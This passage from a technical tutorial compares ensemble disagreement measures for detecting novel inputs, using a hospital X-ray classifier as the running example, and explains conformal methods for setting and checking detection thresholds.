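Xia and Bouganis explain the poor result for mutual information by examining it alongside average entropy. On most of their OOD images, the members' individual predictions were uncertain, which limits how strongly they can disagree, since strong disagreement requires confident predictions of different classes. Mutual information was therefore low on many images that average entropy detected easily.

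Part of this is arithmetic. With C classes, the entropy of the average can't exceed ln C, so mutual information is at most

ln C − average entropy.

With three classes, the disagreement score can be at most 0.199 when the average entropy is 0.9, and at most 0.010 on input Q, where the average entropy is 1.089. For the hospital, a high average entropy therefore rules out a high disagreement score.

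With 200 classes the limit is much looser. ln 200 is 5.30, and the mutual information of five members can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61, so the limit matters only when the average entropy exceeds 3.69. Below that, members could in principle spread their probability over completely different groups of classes. In experiments they mostly don't, plausibly because networks with the same design and training data confuse the same similar-looking classes.

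A second analysis tested whether disagreement, measured by mutual information, adds anything once average entropy is known. At a given average entropy, mutual information had much the same distribution for ID and OOD images. It was slightly higher for the textures, the only set in the analysis where the entropy of the average performed better than average entropy. Mutual information also varied much less than average entropy, so it had little influence on their sum, the entropy of the average, and the two entropy scores performed almost equally well. Xia and Bouganis note that *Deep ensembles work, but are they necessary?* (Abe and others, 2022) includes similar plots but frames the problem differently and reaches different conclusions.

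The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. Its creators selected photographs from unknown classes that a trained ResNet classified confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that this selection made individual members more confident, which left them room to disagree. A new pneumonia that closely mimics one known disease might have the same effect on some members, but it could also lead all of them to confidently make the same wrong diagnosis, in which case neither kind of score would help. The result for similar ImageNet classes suggests that ImageNet-O is not typical of near OOD inputs.

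Ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks do, even though disagreement is such a weak score. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to members making different detection mistakes, which partly cancel when their scores are averaged. The gains from averaging entropy and energy fit this explanation, since neither average measures disagreement about labels. However, they did not measure how much the members' detection errors overlap, so the explanation is well supported but not tested directly.

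### Comparing disagreement measures with one another

Hofman and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that mutual information is the best score for OOD detection. They trained ensembles of five ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the three measures they derive from log loss, Brier loss and zero-one loss. They averaged the AUROCs over three runs.

| OOD inputs | Log loss (mutual information) | Brier loss (variance) | Zero-one loss |
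|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

All three columns measure disagreement. None of the paper's OOD tables includes average entropy, energy or a single network, so even if mutual information had the best result in every row, one of these omitted baselines could still do better. The results are therefore consistent with Xia and Bouganis's findings but don't test them.

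They do show that the zero-one measure is a poor choice for this task. It is zero whenever the members' top classes agree, and the resulting ties put a ceiling on the AUROC. Suppose that the members agree on the top class for 90% of ID images and 45% of OOD images. Even if every other OOD image outranks every ID image, the AUROC is only

0.55 + 0.45 × 0.90 / 2 = 0.75.

No threshold could catch more than 55% of the OOD images without flagging everything.

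Variance performed almost as well as mutual information with CIFAR-10 as the known data, but much worse when Hofman and colleagues used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In the ImageNet experiment, they applied Monte Carlo dropout to one pretrained network. With SVHN images as the novel inputs, the AUROC was 0.969 for mutual information, 0.580 for variance and 0.857 for the zero-one measure. With CIFAR-100 images, it was 0.876, 0.753 and 0.721, respectively.

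The paper's explanation is that log loss penalises overconfident predictions. Another possible reason is that variance gives too little weight to differences spread over many classes, which would matter if the network spread its probability widely on unfamiliar images. In the earlier example, where two members each spread their probability over a different half of ImageNet's classes, the squared distance is only 0.004, but the mutual information is 0.693.

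Suppose instead that, on a familiar photograph, two members divide their probability between the same two classes, predicting (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The squared distance is then 0.08 and the mutual information is 0.020. This photograph ranks above the earlier example by variance but far below it by mutual information. The difference would matter much less with the hospital's three classes.

### Total variation against mutual information

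Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared disagreement measures more broadly in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They used six methods of producing several predictions per input, including ordinary five-member ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles that share weights to reduce computation. They trained each method ten times and applied six measures to the same predictions.

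Mutual information, variance and a Wasserstein distance all treat the members' predictions as equally likely samples. The Wasserstein score is the sum of the members' total variation distances from the central prediction closest to all of them. On input S, the centre is member 2 and the score is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. On input R, the score is 1.70.

The other three measures use only the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, then measure the set of all predictions that fit within those limits. The most successful was the generalized Hartley measure, which takes every group of classes into account. With two classes, it is the gap between the members' highest and lowest probabilities for one class, which is also the largest total variation distance between any two members.

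| Known / OOD inputs | Mutual information | Variance | Wasserstein | Generalized Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships / ships from other collections | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Ships / corrupted ship images | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.766 | 0.769 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10 / clothing images | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

The AUROCs are averages over all six methods. The Wasserstein distance beat mutual information in every row, by 0.009 to 0.052. Wang and colleagues suggest that it captures the spread of the members' predictions more directly. This result is the closest available evidence that total variation, which ERD uses, is a good choice for members not trained to disagree. The evidence is indirect because the study didn't test average pairwise total variation.

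The generalized Hartley measure did better still, but the computation grows with the number of groups of classes. Ten classes form 1,024 groups, and a hundred form about 10³⁰. The hospital had only eight groups, so it could use this measure.

Mutual information and variance each scored highest in two of the four rows, so the advantage that Hofman and colleagues found for mutual information is not general. The results are also averages over six methods, so the order could differ for ordinary ensembles alone. This study, too, compared disagreement measures only with each other. The evidence for Raina's logit disagreement is similarly limited to the extent that it consists of outperforming mutual information, because a single network's entropy could also do that on ImageNet.

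### Where disagreement beat doubt

Toure and Stephens included a baseline that doesn't measure disagreement, and it performed worse than the measures that do. They used Bayesian neural networks and treated repeated random draws of the weights as ensemble members. In the first test, a network trained on images of clothing had to flag handwritten Japanese characters as novel.

The second test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The network used 44 measurements to predict whether an adult patient would die, and newborns served as the OOD inputs. The researchers replaced each newborn's age with the average adult age so that newborns could not be detected by their age.

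| Score | Clothing / characters | Adults / newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Variance | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Sum of per-class contributions | 0.735 | 0.815 |

Top probability was one of the weaker baselines on ImageNet, so a stronger baseline might have narrowed the gap on the clothing images. Entropy would not have helped for the patients, because with only two outcomes the entropy of the average prediction depends only on its top probability, and the two scores rank patients identically. The AUROC of 0.688 therefore applies to both scores, provided the top probability comes from the average prediction, as it does in the paper's retina experiment.

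The average scores may explain why doubt was less useful here than on ImageNet. The top probability was still about 0.90 on the Japanese characters, compared with 0.95 on clothing. The networks were confident about images that had no correct answer, which made it possible for them to disagree with one another, and mutual information was 5.9 times as high as on clothing.

On the medical records, top probability did badly for a different reason. Death is hard to predict even for familiar patients, so the average top probability was only 0.75 for adults, and it fell only to 0.69 for newborns. A low top probability is a poor sign of novelty when it is also common in routine cases. This explanation is inferred from the averages. Toure and Stephens explain the differences between the disagreement measures, but not why top probability did so badly.

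Comparing average scores can be misleading. In the same experiment, variance averaged 1.71 times as high for newborns as for adults, the largest ratio of the three disagreement measures, but it had the lowest AUROC. A few very high scores can raise an average without separating most newborns from most adults.

Dividing by the average probability helps here because it gives the same variance more weight when the average prediction is more confident. With two classes, the sum of per-class contributions is the summed variance divided by 4m(1 − m), where m is the average probability of one class. This divisor is 1 when m is 0.5 and 0.19 when m is 0.95, so the same variance counts about five times as much at 0.95.

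With an ordinary five-member ensemble, all these differences almost disappeared. On the medical records, the sum of contributions scored 0.753, mutual information 0.752 and variance 0.750. Switching from the Bayesian network to the ensemble lowered the score of mutual information by 0.050, about 25 times the gap between mutual information and variance within the ensemble. Toure and Stephens conclude that, in general, how a model produces its predictions matters at least as much as the measure applied to them.

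A novelty detector should use disagreement about all the known classes, even if the hospital is most concerned about one dangerous disease, because nobody knows beforehand which known classes a new disease will resemble. In the medical records, the contribution of the fatal outcome alone had an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.815 for both outcomes together. On the clothing images, the ten classes taken separately had AUROCs between 0.537 and 0.683, while their sum had an AUROC of 0.735.

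### The same images, two kinds of members

One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the ensemble members, although it concerns errors on known diseases, not novelty. Toure and Stephens used a model to grade photographs of retinas and referred the most uncertain ones to a doctor. Among the photographs not referred, they measured how often the model graded a severe case as mild, summarised over all referral rates.

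With members drawn from a Bayesian network, mutual information scored 0.436 and entropy 0.604. With members from Monte Carlo dropout, on the same test photographs, the scores were 0.425 and 0.249, so the better measure changed even though the task and the formulas stayed the same. Toure and Stephens suggest that dropout's cruder samples leave out information that is still present in the uncertainty the members share.

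When ensemble members share a frozen pretrained network, their disagreement may partly reflect messy labels. In another experiment, Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, which should increase doubt but not disagreement. When they trained the whole Bayesian network, mutual information changed by at most 0.4% for a 10% rise in average entropy. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian last part, it changed by between 7% and 18% for the same rise. A hospital whose experts often dispute the diagnosis should expect those disputes to have some effect on the scores from such an ensemble.

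### What decides the winner

Comparing the studies' designs side by side makes their results easier to reconcile. The entries on confidence for ERD and for the Bayesian networks are inferences from the reported scores.

| Study | Trained to disagree? | Confident on OOD inputs? | Scores besides disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Țifrea and colleagues, ERD | Yes | Yes, at least on far OOD | Entropy of the average | Disagreement wins, mainly with many classes |
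| Țifrea and colleagues, ordinary | No | Not reported | Entropy of the average | Nearly equal |
| Xia and Bouganis | No | Mostly not, except on ImageNet-O | Entropy, energy, top probability | Disagreement loses, except on ImageNet-O |
| Toure and Stephens | No | Yes on characters; on the records, adults were doubtful too | Top probability | Disagreement wins |
| Hofman and colleagues | No | Not reported | None | Mutual information is the best disagreement measure |
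| Wang and colleagues | No | Not reported | None | Generalized Hartley is best, then usually Wasserstein |

Only the first four rows bear on whether to measure disagreement at all. In these, disagreement tends to be the better score when the members are confident on OOD inputs, or when they are about as uncertain on familiar inputs as on unfamiliar ones. It does worse when unfamiliar inputs make all the members less confident. Training members to disagree helps because it makes them confidently predict different classes, but the results for the Bayesian networks show that such training isn't strictly necessary. Four rows from three papers are too few to establish a rule, and the studies differ in many other ways.

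The four example inputs show the same pattern. Suppose 80% of the hospital's familiar X-rays resemble P, where the members all make the same confident prediction, and 20% resemble Q, where they all make the same uncertain one. The AUROC then depends on the members' predictions for X-rays of the new disease.

| X-rays of the new disease resemble | Mutual information | Average entropy | Entropy of the average |
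|---|---|---|---|
| R (confident conflict) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Q (shared doubt) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| R and Q, half each | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Average entropy is worse than guessing in the first row because the members are as confident on R as on P. Mutual information is zero for both P and Q, so it does no better than guessing in the second row. The entropy of the average does well throughout, so it is a sensible default for an ordinary ensemble with few classes. However, its perfect score in the first row is fragile because R outranks Q by only 0.01. With 100 classes, inputs on which the members confidently disagree could easily rank below inputs on which they are all unsure.

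To find out which row it is closer to, the hospital can use the tuberculosis X-rays it left out of training as a stand-in for a new disease. It should compute average entropy and mutual information as separate scores, both for these X-rays and for held-out X-rays of the remaining conditions. If only mutual information separates the two groups, a disagreement score is the better choice. If only average entropy does, the hospital should use that or test average energy, and it may not need to measure disagreement. If both do, the entropy of the average combines them without extra computation. The hospital should also include a single network's entropy and energy in the comparison, because an ensemble that can't beat them isn't worth running for this purpose.

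## Setting the threshold from known data

Input S has an average pairwise total variation of 0.267, which might be unusually high for some ensembles but not others. To interpret this score, the hospital can check how often held-out ID X-rays score at least that high. A threshold set from these scores controls the false alarm rate but not the detection rate, because ID scores don't show how novel inputs will score.

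### The rank rule

The usual procedure starts from a target false alarm rate a, such as 5%:

1. Set aside a calibration set of n ID inputs that play no part in training or in choosing the members, the measure or the combination.
2. Score them with the finished ensemble and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(1 − a)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
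4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold t, and flag any new input that scores above it.

Suppose nine calibration X-rays have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.40. For a target of 20%, k is 8 and t is 0.22, so the detector flags S (0.267) and R (0.85). For 10%, k is 9 and t is 0.40, so it flags only R. For 5%, k is 10, but there is no tenth score, so it flags nothing.

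The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new input along with the calibration inputs. If the new input is also ID and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The score exceeds t only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, so the chance of a false alarm is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than a. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, k is 95, and the rule flags an ID input if its score takes one of the top five of the 100 places. The rule can flag an input only if n is at least 1/a − 1, so a target of 5% requires at least 19 calibration inputs and a target of 1% at least 99.

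Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study an equivalent form of this rule. For scores where higher means more suspicious, the conformal p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

Flagging an input when p ≤ a gives the same decisions as comparing its score with t. In the example, the p-value is 0.2 for S and 0.1 for R. A p-value of 0.03 means that at most about 3% of familiar X-rays would get a p-value that low, not that this X-ray has a 3% chance of being familiar.

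The guarantee assumes that the calibration inputs and a new ID input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not when the calibration X-rays come from one scanner and the new ones from another. The assumption also fails if the calibration set contains other X-rays of patients in the training set, because the members may agree more about these patients than about new ones. The hospital should therefore put all of a patient's X-rays in either the training set or the calibration set.

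### The rate a particular hospital gets

The 5% guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. The hospital has only one, and it uses the resulting t for every later patient. Bates and colleagues point out that a guarantee that holds only on average may not satisfy a user with a single calibration set.

For continuous scores, the false alarm rate that a hospital actually gets follows a known distribution, Beta(n + 1 − k, k). To see why, replace each calibration score with the share of all ID inputs that score lower. These shares are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the score, and the k-th lowest of n uniform numbers follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k). The false alarm rate is 1 minus that number. If μ is its mean, (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), its standard deviation is

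√( μ(1 − μ) / (n + 2) ).

The table shows results for a 5% target. The last two columns give a stricter rank that keeps the rate at or below 5% with at least 90% probability.

| n | Rank k | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% | Stricter rank | Mean rate at the stricter rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95 | 2.2 points | 44% | 98 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 0.7 points | 48% | 960 | 4.1% |
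| 10,000 | 9,501 | 0.2 points | 49% | 9,529 | 4.7% |

With 99 calibration inputs, about one hospital in ten would get a false alarm rate above 8%. If such a hospital screened 500 familiar X-rays a week, it would average more than 40 false alarms instead of 25. The excess would persist in later weeks because they all use the same threshold.

The stricter rank depends on the ideal threshold, which exactly 5% of ID inputs exceed. The chosen t is too low if no more than n − k calibration scores exceed this ideal threshold. The number that do follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 0.05. With n = 99, the chance that at most one score exceeds it is 3.9%, and the chance that at most two do is 12.2%. To keep the risk of setting t too low below 10%, only one calibration score may lie above t, so t is the second-highest score and k is 98. The same calculation gives k = 960 for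 1,000 inputs. The stricter guarantee requires at least 45 calibration inputs, compared with 19 for the average guarantee.

Lower targets need more calibration data because, as Bates and colleagues note, the spread of the rate relative to its mean is roughly proportional to 1/√(na). For the same relative precision, a target of 1% needs five times as many calibration inputs as a target of 5%. Even with 1,600 inputs and a target of 1%, the real rate has about a 3% chance of being above 1.5%.

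The stricter rank is valid only for a target chosen in advance. If the hospital tries several thresholds on the calibration scores and then picks one, it needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Bates and colleagues construct several such bounds. For 1,000 inputs and 90% confidence, one of these, the Simes adjustment, raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The hospital would then have to use rank 968 instead of 960 for a target of 5%.

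Such protection can lower the detection rate slightly or severely, depending on how well the score separates novel from familiar inputs. In one set of experiments, Bates and colleagues chose the flags so that on average no more than 20% of them would be false. They compared ordinary p-values with adjusted ones that keep to this limit for at least 90% of users. The adjustment lowered the detection rate only from 98.1% to 98.0% on the Shuttle benchmark, where the outliers were easy to find, but from 42% to 10% on a benchmark of handwritten digits.

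### Tied scores

The Beta distribution assumes continuous scores, but label mismatch takes only a few values. With three members, the average mismatch over pairs is 0 if all agree, 2/3 if one dissents and 1 if all three differ. Suppose that 880, 100 and 20 of 1,000 calibration X-rays have these scores. A threshold of 0 flags the 120 X-rays that score above it (12%), and a threshold of 2/3 flags 20 (2%), so no threshold gives a rate between 2% and 12%.

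For a target of 5%, the rank rule picks the 951st lowest score, which is 2/3, so the false alarm rate is about 2%. The guarantee still holds, but the detector flags fewer inputs than the hospital intended and misses more novel ones than necessary. If the code mistakenly flags scores equal to t as well as those above it, the rate rises to 12%. With continuous scores, the same mistake would change the decision for only one of the 1,000 calibration inputs.

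To reach 5%, the detector can flag every input with a score of 1 and a random 30% of those with a score of 2/3, because 2% + 0.30 × 10% = 5%. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) suggest breaking ties by adding a little random noise to every score, which has almost the same effect. If the noise is smaller than the gaps between the values, the 951st lowest score falls among the 100 inputs that originally scored 2/3, with 29 of them above it.

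Random flagging is awkward to defend in a hospital because two patients with identical predictions may get different decisions. A second score is a better tie-breaker. For example, the detector could take the X-rays on which one ensemble member dissents and flag those with the highest average pairwise total variation. The rank rule applies to the combined ordering as it does to a single score, provided the hospital chooses the tie-breaker before looking at the calibration scores.

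A larger ensemble has more possible values of average mismatch. Five members can split in seven ways, with average mismatches of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. A value of 0.9 requires at least four classes and a value of 1 at least five, so the hospital, with its three classes, would get only five values. Extra values help only if they separate inputs that would otherwise tie at the threshold. If all five members agree on 88% of familiar X-rays, those X-rays all score 0, and the detector still can't have a false alarm rate between 12% and 100% without a tie-breaker.

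The zero-one measure has ties at 0, and scores that look continuous can have ties too. Total variation can be 0 for many inputs if the members' probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds them to those values. Counting the distinct scores in the calibration set is a quick way to check for ties.

### Unnoticed novel inputs in the calibration set

A calibration set collected during an outbreak may include patients with the new disease. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 X-rays show the new pneumonia and score higher than all the others. The threshold t is still the 951st lowest score, so 49 scores lie above it, but 30 of these belong to novel inputs. Only 19 of the 970 ID inputs score above t, so the expected false alarm rate is 20/971, or 2.1%, instead of 5%.

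The detector is therefore too strict. With 60 such patients, the threshold would lie among the novel scores, and the detector would miss about 18% of new cases even though the score separates the two groups perfectly. Contamination raises the false alarm rate only if novel inputs tend to score unusually low. If the 30 patients all had the lowest scores in the set, the expected false alarm rate would be 5.1%, so this risk is small.

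Bashari and colleagues confirmed the loss of detection in experiments with CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other image collections as the source of outliers. When outliers made up 5% of the calibration set, the false alarm rate was 0.4%, below the target of 1%. A calibration set without outliers would have nearly doubled the detection rate.

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration inputs without checking them removes familiar inputs as well as outliers. In the same experiments, deleting the top 5% raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%, well above the 1% target. Bashari and colleagues propose having experts examine the 50 highest-scoring calibration inputs and removing only the confirmed outliers. This kept the false alarm rate at 0.8% and recovered most of the lost detection. Labeling 50 randomly chosen inputs instead, and calibrating only on the clean ones, was useless because 50 inputs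 are too few for a 1% target. A hospital with 1,000 calibration X-rays could follow the proposed procedure with an afternoon or two of expert time.

### Thresholds for a target detection rate

A hospital may care more about catching 95% of patients with a new disease than about the exact number of false alarms. Known inputs alone cannot guarantee that detection rate, but Țifrea and colleagues mention a method that can, using a contaminated set as well as a clean one. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents the method, with the example of an automated survey of freshwater insects that encounters species missing from its training data.

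The method needs the share w of novel inputs in the contaminated set, but not which inputs they are. For any threshold t, let F with a subscript be the share of a group that scores at or below t. The contaminated set is a mixture of familiar and novel inputs, so

F_mixed = (1 − w) F_clean + w F_novel.

Solving for the share of novel inputs that the detector would miss gives

F_novel = ( F_mixed − (1 − w) F_clean ) / w.

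Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 X-rays in the mixed set are novel and that 95% of clean X-rays score at or below t. About 855 of the 900 familiar X-rays in the mixed set should then score at or below t. If 860 mixed X-rays do, about 5 of them must be novel, so the estimated miss rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%. To choose a threshold, Liu and colleagues repeat this calculation for every score in the two sets and take the highest one whose estimated miss rate is within the target.

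The answer depends heavily on w. If 12% of the mixed X-rays are really novel, the set has 880 familiar X-rays, of which 836 should be below t. That leaves 24 of the 120 novel ones below t, so the detector misses 20% of them instead of 5%. Overestimating w is safer for detection because it leads to a lower threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds when w is overestimated, provided that, for every threshold, the contaminated set has at least as large a share of scores above it as the clean set.

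In their experiments on six standard datasets, overestimating w by up to one percentage point raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points but the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. A hospital that assumes a large outbreak to be safe could therefore get too many false alarms for the detector to be usable.

Sampling error is a second difficulty, because the formula divides a small difference by a small share. In the example, the count of 860 has a standard deviation of 11, more than twice the 5 missed patients it is used to estimate. If the clean set also has 1,000 X-rays, the estimated miss rate of 5% has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

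Liu and colleagues calculate how much data is enough. Let q be the miss rate that the algorithm aims for, and ε an allowance for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is no more than q + ε if each set has more than

½ ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − w)/w)²

inputs. For q, ε and δ of 0.05 and w of 0.10, this is about 315,000 inputs in each set to guarantee a detection rate of 90%. If half the mixed inputs are novel, it falls to about 7,900. The formula is a worst case, and Liu and colleagues found it to be loose.

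Their simulations used less data. For a target detection rate of 98%, with two sets of 1,000 inputs and 10% novel, the detection rate averaged 96.0%. The false alarm rate averaged 6.2%, compared with 3.7% for the ideal threshold. With 100 inputs in each set and only 1% novel, the detection rate averaged 71%. The estimated miss rate can also fall as t rises, or even be negative, which is impossible for a true miss rate. Correcting this didn't help overall. With 1,000 inputs, it raised the detection rate to 98.2% but the false alarm rate to 42%.

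The guarantee covers only novel inputs from the same distribution as those in the contaminated set. If the set contains cases of a new pneumonia, the threshold may fail for a second unknown disease that appears later. The guarantee still holds if the share of novel inputs changes.

If a hospital using ERD takes its weekly batch as the contaminated set, it should hold back part of the batch from fine-tuning and use only that part to set the threshold. ERD trains its members to disagree about the novel inputs in the fine-tuning data, so those inputs may score higher than new patients with the same disease, and t would then be too high. Liu and colleagues took a similar precaution with the clean set. Their detector combined many small models, and they scored each clean input using only the models that hadn't trained on it.

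### How a correct threshold goes wrong

Four mistakes or changes can make the real error rates differ from the intended ones, and each leaves different signs.

Reusing calibration data can cause extra false alarms. ERD needs held-out ID inputs to decide when to stop fine-tuning, and it is convenient to set the threshold from the same inputs. But fine-tuning stops where the members do best on those inputs, so the members may disagree less about them than about new ID inputs. If so, the threshold will be too low. The effect may be small if the data were used only to choose among a few stopping points, and larger if they also guided the choice of score and training settings.

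Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) faced the same problem in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, where their method uses calibration scores during training to create artificial outliers. They point out that this breaks exchangeability, so they keep a second calibration set for the final p-values. The hospital should likewise use one set for early stopping and another for the threshold.

A third set of ID X-rays, used as a test set, shows whether reuse has pushed the flagged share above the target. If the calibration and test sets each have 1,000 inputs and the target is 5%, chance alone gives the flagged share of the test set a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage point. A result of 6% would be unremarkable, but 8% would suggest a problem. Reuse causes an excess from the first day, even when the test set comes from the same scanners and months as the calibration set.

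When the ID data drift, the false alarm rate is right at first but changes later. A new scanner or a change in the mix of familiar patients can cause this. Suppose the detector flags 15% of tuberculosis X-rays and 3% of other familiar ones. If a sixth of patients have tuberculosis, the overall false alarm rate is 5%. If their share doubles to a third, the rate rises to 7%, even though the X-rays within each group look the same as before.

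Either drift or an outbreak of a new disease can increase the number of flags. If experts diagnose most of the additional flagged patients with known conditions, the cause is drift. A more sensitive check is to compute p-values for recent patients with confirmed known conditions, including some whom the detector did not flag. Without drift, and with few ties, the histogram of these p-values should be roughly flat. If low p-values are too common, the hospital needs newer calibration data.

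Any update to the ensemble also makes the old threshold invalid. A sudden jump or drop in the number of flags on the day of the update is a sign of this. Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, explain that the standard guarantee depends on scoring all inputs with one trained model. The hospital therefore can't reuse old calibration scores after an update, but it can score the calibration X-rays again with the new ensemble. Because ERD fine-tunes its members every week, the hospital has to do this weekly. If it has since added the calibration X-rays to the training data, it needs new X-rays for calibration.

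Cheng and colleagues also offer a method for models that keep changing. It compares a new input with each earlier input, using the model as it was just before that earlier input arrived. When applied to detection, the method flags the new input if it scores higher than the earlier one in at least (1 − a)(n + 1) of the n comparisons. The guarantee is weaker because the false alarm rate may reach 2a in the worst case, or 10% for a target of 5%. After a year of weekly updates, the hospital would also have to run 52 ensembles on every new X-ray, which is much more complicated than rescoring 1,000 calibration X-rays each week.

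Updates can also change which inputs count as familiar. Once the experts have labelled the new pneumonia and added it to the training data, it is an ID class. A calibration set from before the outbreak contains no examples of it, so the threshold doesn't account for how these patients score. If the detector keeps flagging the disease even though the classifier now recognises it, the calibration set needs held-out cases of it.

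The last mistake is to tune the detector on the same OOD inputs that later serve to test it. Țifrea and colleagues criticise several earlier methods for this. Tuning this way makes the reported detection rate too high, but none of the checks above reveals the problem, because the false alarm rate may be exactly on target. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each catch 60% of novel inputs, and the hospital tests each on a different sample of 100. By luck alone, the best version would appear to catch about 69%.

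The exaggeration shows up as a lower detection rate on a kind of novelty that had no influence on the design. The hospital can test for this before deployment. It could choose all its settings with tuberculosis as the left-out class, then train a second ensemble without bacterial pneumonia, set that ensemble's threshold by the same procedure, and measure the detection rate once on bacterial pneumonia X-rays.

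## One threshold for the ensemble or one for each member

A hospital with a five-member ensemble can combine the members' scores and apply one threshold, as in the previous section, or give each member its own threshold and count how many flag the X-ray. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the simplest version of the first approach, averaging the models' OOD scores. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) describes the simplest version of the second, a majority vote in which a tie counts as OOD.

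Voting needs a score for each member, but disagreement is measured between pairs of members. Member 1 makes the same prediction, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), on P, R and S, so no threshold on its output alone can separate the routine case from the one where all three members conflict. Each member must therefore vote with either a single-model score, such as entropy or energy, or its distance from the average prediction m.

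The total variation distance from m is 0.567 for every member on R, while the distances on S are 0.233, 0.067 and 0.167. These distances aren't independent, because every member contributes to m. In the earlier example with one faulty member among five, the faulty member is 0.68 from m and the others are each 0.17 from it. With a threshold of 0.15 for each member, all five flag the input, although only one differs from the others.

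### False alarm rates of voting rules

If each of five members flags 5% of familiar X-rays, the false alarm rate of their vote depends on how often they flag the same ones.

| Members that must flag | Errors independent | Errors coincide | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 22.6% | 5% | 25% |
| At least three | 0.12% | 5% | 8.3% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 5% | 5% |

The first entry is 1 − 0.95⁵, the chance that at least one of five independent members raises a false alarm. The last entry in that column is 0.05⁵, the chance that all five do. If the members always raise false alarms together, every rule gives 5%.

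The last column holds however the members' false flags depend on one another. The five members raise an average of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 false flags per familiar X-ray. A false alarm by majority vote requires at least three of these flags, so the vote's false alarm rate can't exceed 0.25/3, or 8.3%. A majority vote can have a higher false alarm rate than the 5% of each member.

For a hospital that screens 500 familiar X-rays a week, flagging an X-ray whenever any member does could produce between 25 and 125 false alarms. Real members fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap, and their individual false alarm rates aren't enough to determine where. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for monitoring industrial processes, flags an observation when at least two of four indicators do. One indicator is based on an ensemble, and *VSCOUT* approximates that ensemble's false alarm rate by assuming independence.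 It checks the final rule on normal data because some of the indicators are correlated.

The hospital should likewise calibrate the vote itself:

1. Use one calibration set to convert each member's score into a conformal p-value, as in the previous section.
2. For each X-ray in a second calibration set, sort the five p-values and take the third lowest.
3. Treat low values as suspicious and apply the rank rule to them.

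A majority vote of five members with the same false alarm rate is equivalent to a threshold on their median p-value, because at least three p-values are at or below a given level exactly when the third-lowest is. For the vote to flag 5% of familiar X-rays, each member could flag 18.9% if their false alarms were independent, but only 5% if they coincided.

### What votes and averages lose

Counting the members whose scores exceed their thresholds ignores how far each score exceeds its threshold. Suppose every member's threshold is 0.50. One X-ray has scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.10 and 0.10, and another has 0.95, 0.95, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.49. A majority vote flags the first but not the second, although the first has an average score of 0.35 and the second has an average of 0.67.

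Averaging keeps these differences, but a member with a large scale can dominate the average. Suppose four members' energy scores on familiar X-rays run from −6 to −2, while the fifth member's run from −60 to −20. On a novel X-ray, the first four members each give −1, higher than on any familiar one, but the fifth gives −50, so the average is −10.8. A familiar X-ray with four scores of −5 and one of −25 averages −9.0 and therefore ranks as more suspicious than the novel one.

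Averaging can fail even when the scores are on the same scale. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) consider two independent scores with standard normal distributions on familiar inputs. If a novel input raises one score by a standard deviation and lowers the other by the same amount, the changes cancel. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a threshold on the sum detects only 5% of such inputs, while testing the scores separately detects about 17%. If both scores rise by one standard deviation, the sum does better, detecting 41% against about 32%.

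### Putting scores on one scale

Converting each member's scores to ranks or p-values removes differences in scale between members. If each member's p-values are computed from its own calibration set, a p-value of 0.02 is equally unusual for every member. However, every score above the highest of n calibration scores gets the same p-value, 1/(n + 1), so p-values can't distinguish between those scores.

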